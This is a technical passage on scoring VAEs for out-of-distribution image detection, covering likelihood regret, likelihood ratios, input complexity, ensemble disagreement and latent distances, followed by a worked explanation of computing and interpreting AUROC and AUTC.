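A discretised mixture of logistics accounts for the order of pixel intensities. The decoder outputs a few weighted bell-shaped curves, and the probability of an intensity is the area under them across that intensity's interval. With a single curve, the penalty, measured as negative log-probability, rises smoothly with distance from the centre. If the curve is centred at 128 with a scale of 5, a pixel of 128 has probability 0.050 and a penalty of 4.3 bits, while a pixel of 148 has probability 0.0035 and a penalty of 8.1 bits.

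Havtorn and colleagues use mixtures of logistics for colour images. Their hierarchical VAE averaged 3.74 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 4.12 for the categorical VAE of Xiao and colleagues (5.94 bits if the 4.12 is in nats). The output distribution may explain the gap, but so may the hierarchical model's extra layers of latent variables. We cannot tell from such figures which model is the better detector, and a threshold chosen for one decoder is meaningless for another.

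### Why the same image can get different scores

The encoder returns a distribution, and each draw from it gives a slightly different ELBO. One draw for the house number might give −11,140 and the next −11,160. A difference of 20 nats hardly matters for the negative ELBO in the example, where the two images are 1,500 nats apart. But many of the alternative scores are small differences between large numbers, so an error of that size could reverse the ranking of two images. Random errors also make the scores of the two groups overlap more, which tends to move the AUROC towards 0.5.

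Averaging over more draws reduces the noise slowly. If single draws have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 1 nat. A score that subtracts one bound from another is also less noisy if the errors in the two bounds rise and fall together. Havtorn and colleagues write the variance of this difference as the sum of the bounds' variances minus twice the covariance between the bounds. They expect the covariance to be positive because the bounds share several terms. Using the same random numbers for both bounds is a simple way to increase the covariance.

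Decoding the encoder's mean instead of a random sample removes the sampling randomness, but the result is no longer an estimate of the ELBO. Randomly binarising test images can also add variation because the input changes between evaluations, so it is best to binarise them once and store the results.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret to measure how far the encoder's answer for an image is from the best possible answer. Let $\tau^*(x)$ be the mean and variance from the trained encoder, and $\hat\tau(x)$ the mean and variance that maximise the ELBO for this one image, with the decoder's parameters $\theta^*$ unchanged. Then

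$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}\big(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(x;\theta^*,\tau^*(x)\big)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the bound for the image with the trained encoder.
2. Freeze the decoder and improve the ELBO for this image by gradient steps, starting from the trained encoder.
3. Estimate the bound again and subtract the first estimate.
4. Restore the trained encoder before moving on to the next image.

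The second step can adjust either all the encoder's weights or only the mean and variance. Xiao and colleagues used 100 steps of the Adam optimiser for the weights and 300 for the mean and variance. Adjusting the weights did slightly better overall, perhaps because changing the latent variables through the encoder keeps them from moving as far.

In the example, refitting raises the ELBO of the house number from −11,150 to −11,090, a regret of 60 nats. The ELBO of the dog rises from −12,650 to −12,630, a regret of 20 nats. The house number now correctly has the higher out-of-distribution score.

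Since the decoder stays fixed, so does $\log p_\theta(x)$, and it drops out of the subtraction. What remains is the reduction in the encoder's error:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_{\tau^*}\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_{\hat\tau}\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big]$$

To get a sense of scale, suppose the exact distribution of $z$ given $x$ is Gaussian and the encoder gets the variances right but the means wrong. Each latent variable then adds half the squared error in its mean to the regret, with the error measured in standard deviations. With 100 latent variables, a regret of 60 nats corresponds to an error of about 1.1 standard deviations in each, and a regret of 20 nats to about 0.63.

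The score relies on the encoder being nearly optimal for ID images and less accurate for OOD ones. It can work even when the VAE reconstructs OOD images well, as the VAEs of Xiao and colleagues often did, and refitting the encoder rarely made a visible difference to the reconstructions. The decoder must stay frozen during refitting. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it too, the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST fell from 0.988 to 0.124, because an unfrozen decoder can fit almost any single image.

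The score depends on the learning rate, the number of optimisation steps and the number of samples $K$, so anyone repeating the test by Xiao and colleagues needs the same values. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. The learning rate here was 0.0001, so 300 steps can move a latent mean by only about 0.03, and the result may be well short of the maximum in the formula. Xiao and colleagues optimise the ELBO but measure the gain with the $K$-sample bound. As $K$ grows, the estimates before and after optimisation approach the same log likelihood, and the regret shrinks towards zero.

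They report slightly under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one importance-weighted likelihood estimate took. At that rate, 20,000 test images would take up to 100 minutes. Havtorn and colleagues object that refitting becomes computationally demanding for large hierarchical VAEs and cannot process images in batches. The second objection applies mainly to refitting the encoder's weights. The version that adjusts only means and variances could in principle handle a batch, since each image has its own parameters.

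Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, replace the refitting with a single backward pass. Their score, ROSE, estimates how much the model would change if the test image joined the training data:

$$S(x) = s(x)^\top F^{-1} s(x), \qquad s(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the gradient of the log likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, and the Fisher matrix $F$ is the average of $s\,s^\top$ over ID images. Dividing by $F$ discounts parameters whose gradients are always large. With only the diagonal of $F$, each parameter contributes its squared gradient divided by its average squared gradient on ID images. For example, a gradient of 10 in a parameter whose squared gradient averages 25 contributes 4, while that parameter's average contribution on ID images is 1.

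The full matrix would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so Choi and colleagues approximate it separately for each layer. They standardise each layer's score using its mean and standard deviation on ID data, set negative values to zero and take the largest. They need to estimate $F$ only once. Unlike likelihood regret, the method does not depend on a VAE's bottleneck, and they also apply it to Glow.

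### The hierarchical likelihood ratio

A hierarchical VAE offers another way to cancel $\log p_\theta(x)$, without gradients. It has $L$ layers of latent variables, from $z_1$, which is next to the image, to $z_L$, which is the most abstract. The decoder draws $z_L$ from the prior, then each lower layer from a distribution that depends on the layer above, and finally the image from $z_1$.

Havtorn and colleagues compare the ordinary ELBO with a second bound that uses the encoder only for the layers above $k$:

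$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}|x)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p_\theta(z_{>k})}{q_\phi(z_{>k}|x)}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

To compute the second bound, one encodes the image, keeps the encoder's values for the layers above $k$, and lets the decoder generate the $k$ lowest layers from them. The decoder fills in the details with what is usual in the training data. In one example with a model trained on faces, sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers came from the decoder. With a VAE trained on clothing, MNIST digits gradually turned into something like clothes. A large difference between the bounds means that the image contains details the decoder would not have supplied, which indicates an OOD input.

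Havtorn and colleagues report that replacing the lowest layer in their Fashion-MNIST model worsened the average bound from 0.420 to 0.476 bits per dimension on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.317 to 0.601 on MNIST. The average ratio is therefore about 0.06 for ID images and 0.28 for OOD images, although the likelihood alone ranks the two datasets in the wrong order.

The same calculation on CIFAR-10/SVHN shows why $k$ matters. With $k=1$, the average difference is about 14.1 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 7.6 for SVHN, which is the wrong order. With $k=2$, the order is correct, with about 50.6 for CIFAR-10 and 61.4 for SVHN.

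Looking at the highest layers' share of the ELBO is not enough, because these layers are too small to influence it much. In the greyscale model, the lowest layer has 1,568 latent dimensions (14 by 14 by 8), and the two above it have 16 and 8. The lowest layer therefore dominates the KL term, and it mostly encodes details that many datasets share.

As with likelihood regret, the log likelihood cancels, leaving the difference between two KL divergences. Each measures how far one way of choosing the latent variables is from the exact posterior. Havtorn and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the ELBO with the importance-weighted bound. With many samples, the encoder's error vanishes and only the divergence caused by replacing the lower layers remains. They report results with one sample and with 250.

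Williamson and colleagues kept this score in 2025 and changed the model underneath it. They divide a fixed budget of $b$ latent dimensions among $N$ layers so that each layer is $r$ times the size of the one below. Layer $i$ gets

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

With 224 dimensions and three layers, $r=0.5$ gives 128, 64 and 32, while $r=0.1$ gives 202, 20 and 2. With $r=0.1$, the top layer can carry very little information about the image, so even ID images may lose their identity when the decoder generates the lower layers. Their definition of the reduced bound takes the higher layers from the prior, the reverse of the original. This is probably a slip, because one of their captions describes it the other way round. An implementation should follow the definition by Havtorn and colleagues.

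### Subtracting complexity or background

The PNG correction mentioned earlier is one version of the input complexity score, which Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed. With $C(x)$ as the length in bits of a losslessly compressed file, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - C(x)$$

Suppose the PNG file of the house number is 1,700 bytes long, or 13,600 bits, and that of the dog is 2,300 bytes, or 18,400 bits. Here are the two invented images under all three scores:

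| | House number | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Negative ELBO (nats) | 11,150 | 12,650 |
| Likelihood regret (nats) | 60 | 20 |
| Negative ELBO (bits) | 16,086 | 18,250 |
| PNG length (bits) | 13,600 | 18,400 |
| Complexity score (bits) | 2,486 | −150 |

The VAE needs 2,486 more bits than PNG to describe the house number but 150 fewer to describe the dog. A high score means the VAE models an image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. One can also read the score as a likelihood ratio, since a file of $C$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-C}$ under the compressor.

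The assumption is that the compressor measures exactly the kind of simplicity that inflates the VAE's likelihood. Havtorn and colleagues note that no compressor is best for every kind of OOD image and that choosing one brings in prior knowledge about the data. Xiao and colleagues found that PNG and JPEG2000 sometimes gave very different results. The compressed file has to contain the same resized pixels that the VAE receives, because the original file may have a different size and format.

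Both terms must be in bits. Leaving the likelihood in nats gives the file length 44% too much weight, which penalises noise more than ID images with long files, because noise is the hardest kind of image to compress. Xiao and colleagues say the score fails on noise because the gap in complexity outweighs the gap in likelihood. They report an average likelihood gap between noise and CIFAR-10 of 1.86 nats (2.68 bits) per dimension, and they don't mention a conversion when describing the score. If they subtracted bits from nats, the units may account for part of the failure.

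Ren and colleagues use a second generative model in place of the compressor. They treat an input as a background part $x_B$, such as the black area around a shirt, and a semantic part $x_S$ that carries the patterns specific to the training data. If the parts are independent, the likelihood is a product, and a background model with parameters $\theta_0$ can cancel one factor:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

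The background model has the same architecture and uses the same training images, but with some randomly chosen pixels replaced by random values. This damages shapes more than general statistics, such as the amount of black. Regularising the weights can also stop the background model from learning too much detail. The share of replaced pixels needs tuning.

If both models give a black background pixel a probability of 0.99, it contributes nothing to the log ratio. If the main model gives a pixel on a shirt's collar a probability of 0.20 and the background model gives it 0.02, the pixel contributes $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. A pixel in a foreign shape may get 0.02 from both models, in which case it also contributes nothing. ID images thus tend to have positive log ratios and OOD images tend to have log ratios near zero, so reversing the sign gives an OOD score.

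The cancellation depends on both models describing the background equally well, and a VAE makes this harder to achieve. Unlike a pixel-by-pixel model, it passes the whole image through a bottleneck, which, as Xiao and colleagues explain, smooths out the background and weakens the contrast between the two models. There is a second difficulty. With VAEs, one subtracts one lower bound from another:

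$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\theta_0}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} - \mathrm{KL}_\theta(x) + \mathrm{KL}_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The last two terms are the two encoders' errors. These errors can be unequal, so the difference between the bounds can be larger or smaller than the true ratio. Importance-weighted estimates with a large $K$ reduce the problem.

### Disagreement between models

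Many settings of a decoder's parameters fit the training data about equally well. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato base their disagreement score on the assumption that the resulting models agree on familiar images, where the data constrain them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

To get the models, they replace the optimiser with a sampler, which keeps moving through plausible parameter settings instead of settling on one. After an initial epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, they save a copy of the parameters after every epoch. For each of the $M$ saved models, they estimate the likelihood of the image by importance sampling and normalise the results so that they sum to one:

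$$w_m = \frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(x|\theta_j)}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m^2}$$

$D$ is the effective number of models that explain the image. It equals $M$ if all likelihoods are the same and approaches 1 if one model dominates. A low value suggests an OOD input, so the OOD score is $-D$.

Suppose an image has log likelihoods of −1,000, −1,001 and −1,005 nats under three models. The weights are 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005, and $D$ is 1.66. The log likelihoods differ by at most half a percent, yet one model gets most of the weight. With differences of tens of nats, $D$ would be practically 1. If ID images also produce such differences, the score can fail to rank images. Sampling errors of a few nats in the likelihood estimates can also change the score considerably.

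Another score for a group of models is WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi brought to OOD detection:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Low WAIC values also suggest an OOD input. The three log likelihoods in the example have a mean of −1,002 and a variance of 4.67, so WAIC is −1,006.67. Ren et al. and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato each computed WAIC from five independently trained models, with different random starting points and data orders.

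WAIC includes the likelihood as a term, so unlike $D$ it depends on the likelihood's overall level. Adding 500 nats to all three log likelihoods would leave $D$ at 1.66 but raise WAIC by 500, so WAIC can still score a simple out-of-distribution image as familiar unless the variance is large enough to compensate. WAIC also depends on the units, so two papers could both report it and use quite different scores. If the example were a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, its mean in bits per dimension would be −0.47 and its variance about a millionth, and the variance term would have almost no effect.

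### Distances in the latent space

The encoder places every image somewhere in the latent space, and an unfamiliar image may end up far from where the training images are. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the training data's own spread:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the encoded training images. Suppose two uncorrelated latent variables have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A point that is 0.5 from the mean in both is half a standard deviation away in the first and five in the second, so its Mahalanobis distance is 5.02.

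Taylor Denouden and colleagues combined this distance with the reconstruction error $\ell$, originally for ordinary autoencoders:

$$\mathrm{novelty}(x) = \alpha\,D_M\big(E(x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(x, D(E(x))\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder. For their VAEs, Xiao and colleagues take $E(x)$ to be the mean of the encoder's Gaussian. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each one divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding term on ID validation images, which puts the two terms on a common scale.

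The score is high for images that are far from the training data, badly reconstructed or both. But an out-of-distribution image that is easy to reconstruct has a lower second term. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 for the distance and 1,500 nats for the reconstruction error. If the house number has a distance of 12 and an error of 11,000 nats, it scores 12/2 + 11,000/1,500 = 13.33. If the dog has a distance of 10 and an error of 12,490 nats, it gets the same score, because the house number's lower error offsets its greater distance.

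*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) changes the VAE to make these two signals more useful. Its model, ProtoDistVAE, learns a prototype for each class, a point in the latent space around which the encodings of that class should gather. The KL term pulls each encoding towards a Gaussian around its class's prototype instead of towards a single prior. A classification loss keeps the classes apart, but it pulls only weakly near the prototypes so that the encodings do not collapse into single points.

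One score for a test image is the distance to the predicted class's prototype divided by the sum of the distances to all prototypes. With ten classes, an image at distance 1 from its predicted class's prototype and 9 from each of the others has a ratio of 1/82, or 0.012. An image equally far from all ten has a ratio of 0.1, the highest possible value. The ratio flags images between the classes, but it would miss an out-of-distribution image that happens to land close to a prototype.

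The reconstruction error is meant to catch those. They measure it with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a pretrained network and is calibrated to match human judgements of similarity. They rescale both signals with percentiles from ID validation images and, in their main tests, use the larger one as the score. If the ratio rescales to 0.4 and the reconstruction error to 1.3, the image scores 1.3.

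This score relies on more information than the others, because training requires class labels and the LPIPS network was trained on images outside the ID dataset. Anyone comparing it with the unsupervised scores should state both advantages. Since LPIPS is not a log probability, the model also doesn't provide a likelihood in bits per dimension.

### Signs and computing costs

The definition of a score is enough to determine its sign. For each score, the table lists the quantity that ranks images from least to most unfamiliar and anything the score requires beyond a trained VAE.

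| Score | Rank images by | One-off cost | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ELBO | $-\mathcal{L}$ | None | One encoder pass, one decoder pass per draw |
| Likelihood regret | $\mathrm{LR}$ | None | 100 or 300 optimisation steps and two bound estimates |
| ROSE | $\mathrm{ROSE}$ | Fisher matrices from ID images | One backward pass |
| Hierarchical ratio | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ | A VAE with several latent layers | $L-1$ forward passes to test every level |
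| Input complexity | $-\log_2 p_\theta - C$ | None | One likelihood estimate and one compression |
| Background ratio | $-\mathrm{LLR}$ | A second VAE | Two likelihood estimates |
| Bayesian VAE | $-D$ | Training with a sampler, storing $M$ models | $M$ likelihood estimates |
| WAIC | $-\mathrm{WAIC}$ | Several VAEs, usually five | One likelihood estimate per VAE |
| Mahalanobis and reconstruction | Novelty | Mean and covariance of the encodings | One encoder and one decoder pass |
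| ProtoDistVAE | Combined score | Training with class labels | One encoder, one decoder and one LPIPS pass |

One should choose the score's sign before looking at any OOD images. Reversing a score because its AUROC was 0.2 on one dataset pair would raise the AUROC to 0.8 on that pair, but the reversed score would fail on every pair where the original ranking was correct.

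## Computing and reading AUROC

AUROC summarizes the scores of two groups of images in one number that depends only on the order of the scores. In an invented example, five OOD images have scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 1, and five ID images have scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. The score separates the two groups except for one OOD image, which ranks below four of the ID images.

### Drawing the curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. Flach (2007) gives a quick way to draw it by going through the images from the highest score to the lowest. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing. It moves up by one divided by the number of positives for each positive image, and right by one divided by the number of negatives for each negative image. With five images in each group, every step is 0.2 long.

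| Lowest score flagged | Image added | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | OOD | 0.2 | 0 |
| 8 | OOD | 0.4 | 0 |
| 7 | OOD | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | OOD | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | ID | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | ID | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | ID | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | ID | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | OOD | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | ID | 1 | 1 |

The formula in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) adds up the area under this curve in vertical strips, one for each pair of neighbouring thresholds:

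$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_t (\mathrm{FPR}_t - \mathrm{FPR}_{t-1})\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_t + \mathrm{TPR}_{t-1}}{2}$$

Vertical steps add no area. Each step to the right is 0.2 wide. Four of these are at a height of 0.8 and one is at a height of 1, so the area is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84.

### Counting pairs

The same number can be calculated without a curve, as the fraction of OOD-ID image pairs in which the OOD image has the higher score. Five OOD images and five ID images make 25 pairs. The OOD images with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 each score higher than all five ID images, which gives 20 pairs. The OOD image with a score of 1 scores higher than only the ID image with a score of 0, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84.

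The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve belongs to one ID image, and the curve's height there is the share of OOD images that score higher than that image. The average of these heights is both the area under the curve and the share of correctly ordered pairs. The textbook chapter *Empirical AUC* gives the general theorem that the area equals the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians have used since the 1940s to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

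With 5,000 images in each group there are 25 million pairs, but nobody has to go through them one by one. It is enough to sort the 10,000 scores, number them from the lowest to the highest and add up the ranks of the OOD images. If this sum is $R$, and there are $m$ OOD and $n$ ID images, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{R - m(m+1)/2}{mn}$$

In the example, the OOD images have ranks 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so $R$ is 36 and the AUROC is (36 − 15)/25 = 0.84.

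### Ties

Suppose the misplaced OOD image had a score of 2, the same as one of the ID images. No threshold can separate the two, so the curve moves diagonally up and to the right. The tied pair counts as half in the pair count, which gives 21.5/25, or 0.86, and the strip formula gives the same result. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, explains the half as the average of two extremes. Here, AUROC would be 0.88 if the OOD image were placed first in the tie and 0.84 if it were placed last.

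Most of the software that Muschelli compared counts ties this way, including the Python library scikit-learn. However, two commands in the statistics package Stata gave AUROCs of 0.604 and 0.364 for the same yes-or-no predictor, because one gave no credit for ties.

Continuous scores such as the ELBO rarely produce ties between the groups, but ROSE can, because it sets negative values to zero. Ties also appear when someone passes the detector's decisions to the AUROC function instead of its scores. If the detector flags every image with a score of at least 6, its decisions are only ones and zeros, and the function returns the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. That average is 0.90 here, higher than the correct value of 0.84. An AUROC based on decisions describes only one threshold, so it should not appear in the same column as AUROCs based on scores.

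### What the number reveals

AUROC measures the quality of a ranking. It is the average height of the curve, which is the TPR averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. It differs from accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, because accuracy depends on the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 6 classifies nine of the ten images correctly, and a threshold of 1 classifies six correctly, where scores at or above the threshold are flagged.

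The proportion of OOD images in the test set does not affect AUROC. If the test set contained ten copies of every ID image, 210 of 250 pairs would be in the correct order instead of 21 of 25, and AUROC would still be 0.84.

Swapping the positive class also leaves AUROC unchanged, provided that the sign of the score changes too. If ID images are the positives and a high score means familiarity, the ten scores become −9, −8 and so on, and the same 21 pairs are in the correct order. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* expresses this symmetry as $P(S>E)=P(-E>-S)$, where $S$ and $E$ are the scores of a random member of each class. The AUROCs of Liang and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have the same meaning, even though the two groups chose opposite positive classes. Changing only the class or only the sign would turn 0.84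 into 0.16.

AUROC also stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as converting nats to bits, taking logarithms of positive scores or replacing the score of 9 with 9,000. This helps when comparing VAE scores, which have no common scale. A table can list the AUROC of a negative ELBO in the thousands beside that of a likelihood regret of a few dozen nats.

Two common and seemingly harmless transformations of the scores change their order. The first rescales each dataset's scores separately to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the OOD image with a score of 9 and the ID image with a score of 5 would both get 1, and AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.60. The rescaling has to use the same function for both groups. The second converts log likelihoods into likelihoods. This preserves the order in theory, but a computer rounds a number such as $e^{-11150}$ to zero,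 so every image gets the same score and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Values below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.5 means that a random OOD image is equally likely to rank above or below a random ID image. A value far below 0.5 means that the score separates the groups but puts them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of the score changes an AUROC of $A$ to $1-A$, so 0.01 becomes 0.99, but this does not by itself show that the original detector is excellent apart from a sign error.

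Results from Xiao and colleagues show the problem with this. They scored seven OOD sets with the negative log likelihood of a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the AUROC the same VAE would get with the sign of the score reversed.

| OOD set | AUROC | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.074 | 0.926 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| Constant | 0.258 | 0.742 |
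| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.535 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.506 |
| Noise | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the score's sign would give a nearly perfect AUROC on MNIST, but it would also rank every noise image as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 photograph. Reversing it only for MNIST requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar images will be simple, and that information isn't available when a detector is in use. Code that always reports the larger of $A$ and $1-A$ picks the sign separately for each OOD set without showing that it has done so.

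An inverted ranking can still help in designing a better score, such as the typicality score, whose rule is fixed in advance and has to work on both digits and noise. The AUROC of 0.008 on MNIST shows that the likelihood responds strongly to some difference between digits and photographs, whereas the 0.494 on LSUN gives no sign of such a response.

A score can be informative even when its AUROC is 0.5. Testing the VAE of Xiao and colleagues on an OOD set of half MNIST and half noise images would give an AUROC of (0.008 + 1)/2, or 0.504. This looks like random guessing, but nearly all the digits' scores lie on one side of the CIFAR-10 scores and all the noise images' scores lie on the other. A histogram of the scores would show this separation.

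### What the number hides

All four misordered pairs in the ten-image example come from a single OOD image. If they had come from one ID image with an unusually high score, the error would be a false alarm instead of a missed OOD image, but AUROC would still be 0.84. AUROC depends on how many pairs are misordered, but it doesn't show where on the ROC curve the errors lie.

Two OOD datasets with similar AUROCs can have very different error rates at a particular threshold. In Liang and colleagues' baseline tests, a CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 0.820 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures and 0.841 on uniform noise. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it accepted 66.6% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures and 98.2% of the noise.

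A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss almost every input in a small group of OOD inputs. Suppose that 90% of the OOD images score above every ID image, and that the scores of the other 10% are distributed like those of ID images. AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the test has 5,000 OOD images, the detector can't distinguish 500 of them from ID images, and these could all be of one kind, such as a single digit or typeface. If these 500 images scored below every ID image, AUROC would still be 0.90. Computing AUROC separately for each OOD class would reveal such a group, as would looking at the OOD images with the lowest scores.

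Averaging AUROC over OOD sets makes the same problem worse. A detector with an AUROC of 1 on one set and 0.5 on another has the same average, 0.75, as a detector that scores 0.75 on both. Yet the first detector separates one set perfectly and does no better than chance on the other, while the second is mediocre on both.

An average AUROC depends heavily on which OOD sets the researchers included. The PNG-corrected likelihood averages 0.742 over the seven sets in the table, which suggests a fair detector, but its AUROC on noise is only 0.032. Likelihood regret averages 0.891, and its lowest value is 0.691, on LSUN. If Xiao and colleagues had left noise out of their test, the averages would have been 0.861 and 0.874, and the two scores would have looked almost equally good. An average also gives extra weight to any kind of image that appears in two sets, as small grey pictures do here in MNIST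 and Fashion-MNIST.

Hendrycks and colleagues report averages over all OOD sets in their main tables and the results for each set in an appendix. Averaging is a reasonable way to fit many experiments on one page, but a table of averages should also include at least the lowest AUROC.

### Evaluations that include the threshold

A detector in use needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't supply one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises treating each dataset pair as a separate classification problem, sometimes with its own threshold. A user has to choose a single threshold without knowing which kind of OOD input will come next.

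They demonstrated the consequences with two detectors based on CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN (the method of Liang and colleagues) and SNGP (a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process). They set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of CIFAR-10 images and used that threshold for every OOD set. The table includes their own metric, AUTC, where lower is better.

| Detector | OOD set | AUROC | OOD images missed | AUTC |
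|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.336 |
| ODIN | LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.352 |
| ODIN | SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.404 |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 0.974 | 14.1% | 0.264 |
| SNGP | LSUN | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.161 |
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.183 |

ODIN missed half of the SVHN house-number images despite an AUROC of almost 0.9. A threshold chosen for SVHN would have brought both error rates to 18.5%, but choosing it requires SVHN images.

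The ROC curves already contain these results. FPR depends only on the ID images, so reading every curve at an FPR of 5% means using the same threshold for all OOD sets. AUROC doesn't preserve this information, so publishing the curves would answer part of the criticism.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC measures how much the two groups of scores overlap but not how far apart they are. A detector that gives all ID images scores below 0.1 and all OOD images scores above 0.9 has an AUROC of 1, and so does a detector whose ID and OOD scores are separated at 0.5 with no gap between them. Moving the threshold slightly from 0.5 would cause errors only in the second detector.

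The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is their attempt to measure this gap. One plots the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of OOD images missed) against the threshold as it moves from 0 to 1, and averages the two areas. The result has a simple interpretation. An ID image with a score of 0.3 is a false positive for every threshold between 0 and 0.3, so the area under the FPR curve is just the average ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the FNR curve is 1 minus the average OOD score. With $\bar s$ for an average score,

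$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar s_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \bar s_{\mathrm{ID}})}{2}$$

AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between two averages, and this distance changes with the scale. The ten-image example has average scores of 6.2 and 2.8. Dividing all scores by 10 to fit them into the range from 0 to 1 gives an AUTC of 0.33. Dividing them by 100 instead keeps the same ranking but gives 0.483, close to the 0.5 of a random detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations. This may be tolerable for classifier scores that already lie between 0 and 1. A negative ELBO has no natural upper limit, so the AUTC of a VAE would depend largely on how someone chose to rescale the scores.

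Their own results also give reason to doubt that greater separation makes detection more robust, which they say still needs to be investigated. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN, but it missed over three times as many OOD images at the 5% threshold. It was also no less sensitive to the threshold. When they switched to thresholds chosen with CIFAR-100 as a validation set, the share of missed images fell by 10.9 percentage points for SNGP and by 3.8 for ODIN.

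Their other recommendation is easier to adopt for VAEs. They propose choosing a threshold from ID data or from an OOD validation set not used in the final test, applying it to all OOD test sets, and reporting the resulting FPR and FNR. This adds two interpretable numbers to AUROC and doesn't require rescaling.

### The case for keeping AUROC

A more general objection from statistics is that AUROC seems to apply a different standard to each detector. In a hospital, missing an OOD scan may be ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the best threshold depends on that ratio. AUROC weights every FPR equally. If users always pick the best threshold for their ratio, equal weights on FPR correspond to a different mixture of ratios for each detector, because the ROC curves have different shapes. The mixture should be the same for every detector, because the harm from missing a scan depends on the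 hospital and not on the detector.

The objection relies on the assumption that users choose the best threshold. Without OOD examples they usually can't. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of an image drawn at random from a balanced test, and that a coin toss decides whether to flag an image that ties with it. The expected share of correct decisions is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}}{2} + \frac14$$

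for every detector, whatever the shape of its curve. In the ten-image example this is 0.67. Under this assumption a higher AUROC always means better decisions on average, and the standard is the same for all. Random thresholds are hardly realistic, but they show that AUROC has a consistent meaning when nobody knows which threshold a user will choose.

Most VAE papers test OOD detection without a particular application in mind. Xiao and colleagues use AUROC mainly because the right threshold depends on the application, and they don't test for a particular one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no OOD detection paper that left out AUROC, so it is also the metric most likely to allow comparison with earlier work. They propose AUTC as an addition to AUROC.

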